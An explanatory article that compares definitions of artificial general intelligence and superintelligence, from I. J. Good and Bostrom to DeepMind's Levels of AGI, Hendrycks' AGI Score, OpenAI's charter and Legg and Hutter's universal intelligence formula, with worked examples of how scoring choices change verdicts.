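# What artificial general intelligence would mean: rival definitions, the comparison with a god, and the limits of imagining a greater mind

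## What do the words AGI, superintelligence and godlike AI refer to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a very wide range of cognitive tasks, usually at about human level. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains of interest. "Godlike AI" is a popular label for AI whose knowledge or power would be beyond human control or understanding. The investor Ian Hogarth helped spread the label in 2023 when he wrote about "God-like AI". There is no agreed test for any of these terms. People apply them to chatbots already on sale, to systems they expect in a few years and to machines they think nobody could ever build, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

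Much of the confusion comes from mixing up generality, the breadth of tasks and situations a system can handle, with level, how well it does each of them. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and an early language model in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. The calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it does arithmetic better than any living person and does nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, were general but weak, because they could attempt almost any question but mostly answered badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

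"Better than humans" might mean better than most people or better than all of them. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky (2016) grades performance within a single domain. A subhuman system does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman system beats everybody most of the time and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats everybody by a wide margin. The top grade is optimal performance, which nothing could improve on. The scale needs this grade for domains such as tic-tac-toe, where a careful child can always force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a system that is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

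### Where the words came from

The idea of a machine beyond human intelligence is some thirty years older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, published a version of it in the early 1960s. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard (Good, 1962). Anyone who managed that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. The builders could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively.

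*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) introduced the term "ultraintelligent machine" for a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

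The first step follows from the definition, since a machine that is better at everything is better at designing machines. But the explosion also depends on how much better each successor would be and how long it would take to build, which the definition does not settle. Suppose every generation is 10% more capable than the one before and takes half as long to build, beginning with two years. If there were no physical limits, an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). But if the gains also halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, capability would level off about a fifth above where it started, however quickly the generations came.

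Good is most famous for calling the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. Many writers end the quotation there, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) does. The rest of the sentence, which appears in an extract from a later book on the reading site Bookmate, adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good favored building the machine on that condition, and the abstract of his 1965 paper opens by tying human survival to its *early* construction. The religious comparison is as old as the technical idea, since Good ends the same abstract with the guess that people will probably build "the deus ex machina", the god from the machine, in their own image.

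The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argues that self-copying factories and fully automated armies would make any standoff between equal powers unstable, because each side would fear starting its build-up second. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in place of human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud also thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine that reasons as well as a person does not tire, has direct access to databases and fast calculation, and its owners can copy it without first educating it for twenty years.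 If so, machines would hardly stop at AGI in the sense of "exactly human level".

The current use of the phrase has a separate origin. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad abilities. Its working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Goertzel dates the book to 2005; the usual date is 2007.) Somebody pointed out Gubrud's article only some years later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had used "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but the opposite term, "weak AI", is an odd name for a program as good at chess as IBM's Deep Blue. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel was never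 quite happy with "AGI" either, because no real system will ever be *totally* general.

The meaning then narrowed. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), AGI at first meant a machine that could do any task a person can, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, researchers narrowed this to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. (The article dates the term to the mid-20th century, which is decades too early.) Companies took up the phrase in the 2010s. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a critical account, holds that OpenAI and others used it first as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later as marketing.

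The standard definition of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book of that name uses the word for intellects that greatly outdo humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom's warnings, quotes a second definition, which Bostrom conceded was vague: intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many very general domains. A machine might meet one definition but not the other. If it surpassed the best scientists, lawyers and programmers but was poor at reading people, it might meet only the second. If it was far better than ordinary people at everything but only slightly better than the leading expert in each field, it might meet only the first.

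Researchers still use "superintelligence" in its older sense, but since September 2026 the word has also had an unrelated official use in the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which federal agencies are now supposed to use for all AI. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) points out that the legal definitions have not changed, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI".

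### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, compares them to a baker who improves by baking cakes faster, baking more of them or baking better ones. The comparison fits fairly well.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, which the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, is a detailed computer copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would get through about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost to stop. A dropped teacup takes a little under half a second to reach the floor, which at the lower of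 these speeds would feel like more than an hour. (Bostrom allows it several.)

A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organization. Bostrom imagines a planet like Earth with a million times the population. If one Newton or Einstein appears for every ten billion people, that planet has 700,000 of them alive at once. Companies and universities are collective intelligences too, but they are too modest to qualify. Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* had excluded them because they are not intellects, since nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 book instead allows a collective to qualify if it performs well enough.

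It is unclear how much numbers alone would achieve. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* objected that there may be a thousand times as many composers today as in the 18th century, with better training, yet there are not a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blamed organization, since a large scientific community cannot notice or absorb most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If either explanation is right, a million times as many people would produce much less than a million times the results.

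Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture. Such a mind would be at least as fast as a human one and would think *better*, by a margin at least as large as the one between people and chimpanzees. Bostrom attributes the difference between people and chimpanzees to particular features of the human brain, and infers that there may be other useful talents that no human being has. Slow thinking and small numbers are not why chimpanzees lack language, and intensive training does not close the gap. Raw computing power does not explain it either, since elephants and whales probably have more of it than people do. Any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time invent the other two. But if a problem cannot be split into parts and checked piece by piece, a crowd that tackled it directly might fail where a mind of higher quality would succeed.

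### The ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence

Writers usually arrange these terms as a ladder, a picture that the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe in detail but reject. Narrow AI, on the bottom rung, does a fixed set of tasks. Deep Blue, for example, could beat anyone at chess but could not find a route to city hall. AGI comes next, with the flexibility and roughly the ability of a human being, and superintelligence is at the top. Kurzweil expected machines to climb by degrees, as developers refined their methods and combined them into broader systems. Bostrom described a machine that matches one person, then all of humanity combined, and then far exceeds that. Good's intelligence explosion is a reason to think the upper part of the climb might be quick. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, explaining why there should be anything above it.

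All of these levels are disputed. It is unclear whether language models are still narrow, given that their basic training consists of one task, predicting the next word. Agüera y Arcas argues that this task is special because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that a machine that masters language can go on to do almost anything else. Nobody has settled what "human level" means for a machine that is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, rejects the higher levels, calling a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

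### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems that people now argue about are large language models. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly makes slight changes to those numbers until the network predicts the next fragment of a text well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. In use, the model takes in the text so far, produces one more fragment, adds it to the text and repeats.

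An agent is a model inside a program that gives it a goal and some tools. The model writes out an action, such as running code or opening a web page. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then writes out the next action. This matters for definitions because a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication will get it right once it can call a calculator, so whether the model can multiply depends on whether the tools count as part of it.

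Researchers score and compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. One benchmark, ARC-AGI, which the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019, consists of visual puzzles. A system sees a few example grids of colored squares and has to complete a new pattern by the same rule. The puzzles are meant to test whether the system can pick up a skill it did not learn in training. When OpenAI's o3 model did far better on ARC-AGI than earlier models had, some researchers saw a breakthrough toward AGI, but Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that there was nothing general about the test.

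Benchmarks have two weaknesses. First, developers may have seen the questions. For example, OpenAI helped fund a collection of very hard mathematics problems and had access to them while building o3. Second, a high score on neat problems with known answers is weak evidence that a system can do messy work, where part of the job is to find out what the problem is.

### What people disagree about

One disagreement is about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 overview by an organization that tests AI systems, gives the common definition as matching or exceeding human ability on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR itself uses a stricter definition, which requires automating the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months. An AI that could do most of what an ordinary office worker does in an afternoon,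 but lost track of its work after a week, might meet the common definition but would fail METR's. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, whether it was right depended on how demanding a definition was used.

People also disagree about what would happen once a machine qualified as AGI. Gubrud expected wage labor and global markets to "evaporate". Recht does not think it matters whether a system is generally intelligent, and points out that AI has already had large effects, good and bad, without any agreement that AGI is near. Some definitions include an economic effect. METR lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires the world economy to grow by 10% a year. The growth definition makes "AGI will transform the economy" true by definition, so the claim is no longer a prediction.

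The remaining dispute is whether anyone can think usefully about intelligence beyond human level. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess at the principles its successors would devise. Gubrud described the idea of a technological "singularity", a horizon past which whatever emerges will "exceed our ability to imagine or to comprehend". The same paper nonetheless describes, hour by hour in places, how an arms race would go before that point.

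## Which definitions of AGI use human ability as the measure?

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people. Legg and Goertzel, for example, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) observed in *Position* that this leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?" The people might be unskilled, average, well educated, expert or the best who ever lived. The tasks might be everything a mind can do, everything an employer will pay for, or physical work as well. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would be able to read Shakespeare and tell jokes, but also grease a car and have a fight. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks, including turning written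 mathematical proofs into symbolic form and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has done the mathematical task. A chatbot cannot do the cooking task, however, because it has no hands.

Someone also has to decide how to combine the results. If a machine is brilliant at law but can't remember what happened the day before, whether it passes depends on how far its strengths can make up for its weaknesses.

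### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI", a paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid. The rows grade performance, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The paper's examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | an online service where people do the tasks |
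| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet; this would be superintelligence |

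A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but were only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore classed them as Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

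Above the Emerging level, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Its written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, and its tax advice would presumably be compared with that of people who know tax law. This makes Competent AGI a higher bar than it sounds. No one person can match the median translator, programmer and accountant in the work each trained for, and also match the median worker in most other occupations. A Competent AGI would therefore have a much broader range of skills than any person, even if it were outstanding at none of them.

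The grid does not specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything, but they decline to name a figure. Suppose a test has 60 text tasks and 40 video tasks, and a system is Competent at all the text tasks and none of the video tasks. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means 90%. They want a test that keeps growing as people think of new tasks, and note that it is easier to show that a system has *not* reached a level than that it has, because a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

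Morris and colleagues use a second, separate scale for how much a system does on its own. It runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent, which is fully autonomous. A tool handles small sub-tasks while a person stays in control. A consultant does substantial work, but only when asked. At the expert stage, the AI leads and a person gives feedback. Greater ability makes the higher stages possible but doesn't require them, so a company could use an Expert AGI only to check grammar.

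### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead require an AGI to at least match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They explicitly reject comparison with the combined skills of all educated people. An AI with the all-round abilities of a bright graduate without a profession could therefore satisfy their definition and still fall short of Competent AGI.

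To make the comparison measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory by giving many different mental tests to many people and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major IQ tests now follow it to some degree. One version lists sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out. From the rest they made ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", with 100% meaning AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

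| Domain (10 points each) | An example of what it tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | planning a trip to three cities | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
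| Long-term memory storage | recalling a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | spotting which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | hearing whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copying text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The points are spread very unevenly across abilities. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Neither model earned anything for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia", because the user has to explain everything again in each new conversation. Developers work around it by giving the model large amounts of text at the start, such as all the code for a program. Hendrycks and colleagues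 consider this a poor substitute for memory, because it is expensive and fails on work that takes weeks.

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so later progress in that subject would not raise the total AGI Score, even though AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports a similar ceiling in tests of six generations of Google's Gemini. On most of the tests, accuracy fell as the questions got harder, but on the test of word and fact knowledge, the models did so well that harder questions made little difference.

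The weights are also debatable. Planning a sequence of actions to reach a goal is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. If the three academic domains made up half of the total instead of 30%, GPT-5 would have scored about 68%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the underlying theory, which psychologists developed with no stake in any verdict about AI, from the choices AI researchers made about how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and where to put the pass mark. AI researchers need to disclose those choices.

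### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

Adding up points lets a strength in one domain offset a weakness in another. An AI with full marks in nine domains and zero for storing long-term memories would have an AGI Score of 90%, the simple average of its ten results. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside it.

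A machine that is 90% of the way to AGI by the arithmetic mean is at 0% by the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Because one score is zero, the product and its root are also zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for something in between. A general intelligence, in this view, needs adequate ability in every essential domain, since a machine that cannot remember will struggle to learn, however well it reasons. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable setting, *p*:

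*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten domain scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* between −1 and 1. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58%, its total in the first version of the scores, to 24%. The imaginary machine with nine perfect scores would get a little under 40%.

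This method also has a weakness, which is how it treats scores at or near zero. If the imaginary machine's memory score rose from 0% to 1%, its arithmetic mean would barely move, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 63%. Fourati avoids multiplying by zero by substituting a tiny positive number, which is why GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0%. Substituting 1% would have given about 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to justify one choice over the other.

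Fourati also argues that the stricter scores agree better with independent tests. GPT-5 solved between 10% and 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's benchmark. That result is closer to its stricter score of 24% than to 58%. Fourati uses a different benchmark for GPT-4. Two models and two benchmarks are weak support, especially since the share of puzzles solved is not in the same units as a share of human ability.

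Helen Keller is a human counterexample too. Blind and deaf from the age of nineteen months, she would have scored zero for visual and auditory processing. A geometric mean would therefore put her general intelligence at zero, yet she was a well-educated adult with a degree from Radcliffe College. A zero in one domain is disabling only if no other ability can compensate for it. Keller could read by touch, but it is hard to see what could replace the ability to retain anything new. The effect of a zero therefore depends on which domain it is in, and none of these averages reflects that.

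### Profiles instead of a single score

Google DeepMind's newer framework avoids the problem by not combining the scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed, which is a tenth of the AGI Score, because it depends partly on hardware, and would measure it separately.

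An evaluator following this framework would give the AI a wide range of tests it has never seen, and give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, the evaluator would report the percentage of those people that the AI beats. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary systems and score no real ones. They found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google announced a public competition to build the missing ones (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

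Burnell and colleagues think a machine that falls below the human median in any faculty has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle with some real-world work. This is a demanding standard. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 (and scores followed the usual bell curve), only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. By this standard the other ten would have "significant cognitive weaknesses", even though they hold jobs and raise families. The median in every faculty is therefore a poor guide to what a typical person can do.

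### OpenAI's charter, word by word

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI applies the term AGI to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best-known definition, though almost every word in it needs interpreting. It uses jobs as the measure, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use abilities.

"Highly autonomous" excludes an AI that needs a person to approve every step, however good its work is. Levels of AGI, by contrast, treats ability and autonomy separately. The charter does not specify how long a system must work alone, or whether it may stop to ask a manager a question. The plural "systems" also leaves unclear whether a single AI must do most of the work or a thousand specialist programs could do it between them. On the second reading, the definition does not require generality.

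"Outperform" could mean better, faster or cheaper. Suppose an AI writes slightly worse market reports than a human analyst at a thousandth of the cost. Many employers would choose the AI, but it is unclear whether it has outperformed the analyst. The big surveys of AI researchers avoid this ambiguity by asking about machines that do every task both better and more cheaply. "Humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones. Morris and colleagues place the charter's definition at about the level of Exceptional AGI, the 99th percentile, but the wording doesn't require that reading.

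The words "most" and "valuable" cause the most difficulty, because they depend on prices. In an economy with 60 care workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 office workers who earn $90,000, an AI that outperforms all of the office workers and none of the care workers can do 40% of the jobs, which is not most of them. But office work accounts for $3.6 million of the $5.4 million in total wages, so measured by pay the AI can do two-thirds of the work, and it qualifies as AGI. If competition from the AI then cuts the price of a year's office work to $20,000, office work is worth $800,000, less than a third of the new total, and the AI no longer qualifies, even though its abilities haven't changed. To avoid this, the definition would have to fix a date for the prices, presumably before the AI arrived.

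Some valuable work has no price, such as raising one's own children. Morris and colleagues add that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may not have a clear economic value, although they can contribute to books that sell or to success as a chief executive. They also worry that an economic definition makes AGI depend on whether companies use it. If the law required a human lawyer for every contract, an AI that drafted better contracts than any lawyer might produce no economic value. It is also unclear whether "work" includes physical work. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that physical work is excluded.

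OpenAI has not kept to this wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy, work or value. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### The best experts, and Einstein

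How demanding these definitions are depends mainly on which people they compare AI with. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses "weak" AGI for general-purpose AI at about the average human level, and gives OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, as examples. It calls AI that performs most tasks at expert level only "partial" AGI. METR's definition is similar to "partial" AGI, because it requires expert-level work across the vast majority of non-physical jobs.

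An even more demanding definition requires an AI to match the top experts at all the cognitive work that people can do remotely. Physical work does not count, although the AI might have to direct a laboratory by sending instructions to technicians. "All" is much stricter than "most", because an AI would fail if the best people were still ahead in a single field. The top expert is also a different person in each field, so the AI would have to match the combined abilities of thousands of exceptional people, which would make it close to superintelligence.

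Such a high standard is useful in practice because it marks the point at which an employer who wants the best remote work no longer needs to hire a person, except to save money or because customers prefer people. An AI that only matched the average worker would still leave plenty for specialists to do. But the high standard is very hard to test, because each field has few top experts, their most important work may take years, and often only their peers can judge it.

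*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a January interview in which Hassabis said that an AGI should be consistent across all cognitive tasks, whereas models at the time were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. He also wanted an AGI to be able to invent its own hypotheses. To test this, he has suggested training an AI only on what people knew before Albert Einstein published the general theory of relativity in 1915, then seeing whether it can arrive at the theory.

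The test is appealing because creating a theory is much harder than explaining a known one, and current models have read thousands of explanations of relativity. But it would be difficult to run, because developers would have to remove every later text, including modern editions and commentaries that hint at the answer. That would leave far less writing than companies normally use for training, so a failure might show only that the model had too little to learn from. The test is also far too strict to be a requirement for general intelligence, since almost every physicist alive in 1915 would have failed it. And a pass would demonstrate one extraordinary ability but not the consistency that Hassabis also asks for.

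### Does "human level" mean anything?

Some psychologists think all of these definitions rest on a mistake, because there is no fixed human level to use as a measure. Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told Scientific American that students who pass a calculus class today can do something people a few hundred years ago could not. He does not conclude that today's students are more intelligent, because humanity has accumulated knowledge and schools now teach computation, whereas earlier generations learned to grow food. On this view, IQ tests measure what a culture currently values, and a machine that matched the average adult of 1700 might fall far short of the average adult of 2026.

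Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and some of these work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the same rapid changes in their minds make them poor long-term planners. If Gopnik is right, no mind could be the best at everything, and an average across ten domains would not measure anything real.

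The usual reply is that people are the only general intelligence anyone has to study. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example", and Burnell and colleagues treat human ability as a key reference point, while accepting that parts of it may be irrelevant to machines. This is a good reason to begin with people, and it does not assume that intelligence is a single quantity, because an evaluator can compare a machine with people one ability at a time. But no one can tell from a single example which of its features are essential. People have long-term memories and fairly quick reactions, and no one could learn from studying people alone that a general intelligence needs the memory but not the speed.

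Lupyan's objection is easier to meet. A test can specify a population and a year, as economists measure prices against a base year. "Human level" then means the level of, say, adults with a secondary education in 2026. The choice is arbitrary but workable if everyone uses the same one.

A definition based on human ability would also have to specify which tools people may use. Burnell and colleagues want the people and the AI to have the same tools, but a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if both can use the internet. Morris and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety technology, because hardly anybody now drives that way. More and more people also do their thinking with AI. If they are the standard, the human level rises with every new model, and an AI might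 never pass it. Using people without AI assistants as the standard avoids this problem, but over time there would be fewer such people, and eventually none.

Human tests can also mislead when given to machines. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that a machine that scores well on a law exam cannot necessarily do what a person with the same score could. For a person, the exam is a reasonable sample of a much wider set of skills. Chollet prefers to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Human tests also miss abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of lidar, which some AI systems already use to perceive their surroundings by measuring distances with laser light.

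## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

If a definition left people out, nobody would have to choose a population, a year or a set of permitted tools. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who gave Goertzel the phrase "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, which IQ could not provide because it only compares a person with other people. They condensed what experts' definitions of intelligence had in common into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that into a formula.

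### Universal intelligence, step by step

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The reward is necessary because a machine may not understand an explanation of its goal. A dog wouldn't either, so a trainer rewards it with food. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

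The score of agent *π* in environment *μ*, written *V*(*π*, *μ*), is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. There are infinitely many of these, which makes a plain average impossible, so they give simple environments more weight than complex ones.

Their measure of complexity, *K*(*μ*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A trillion random digits have a high one, because a program that prints them has to contain practically all of them. Every additional bit halves an environment's weight. An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its weighted scores over all environments:

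Υ(*π*) = Σ_*μ* 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is the best. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests count 10 as the right answer, and they want their measure to favor agents that reason in the same way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The principle guides the choice between explanations of one world. Using it to decide how much success in each possible world should count is a further step.

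The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue has a very low universal intelligence because it does well in one environment and badly in almost all the others. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. Excelling at any one complicated task adds very little to an agent's total. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹.

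Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human senses, and they suggest that people might not do much better than some learning programs. The definition is therefore so independent of humans that people could turn out not to be especially intelligent under it.

### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

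The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. To see what difference this makes, suppose there are only three environments and two agents:

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
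| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.256** | **0.266** |

B is slightly more intelligent than A. But another reference machine might describe the first environment in 1 bit instead of 2, while the description lengths of the other two stay the same. The first environment's weight would then double to 1/2, and A would score 0.481 to B's 0.391, even though neither agent had changed.

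Mathematicians usually regard the choice of machine as harmless. Any such machine can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program, so switching machines can add at most a fixed number of bits to *K*. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. But *K* is in the exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

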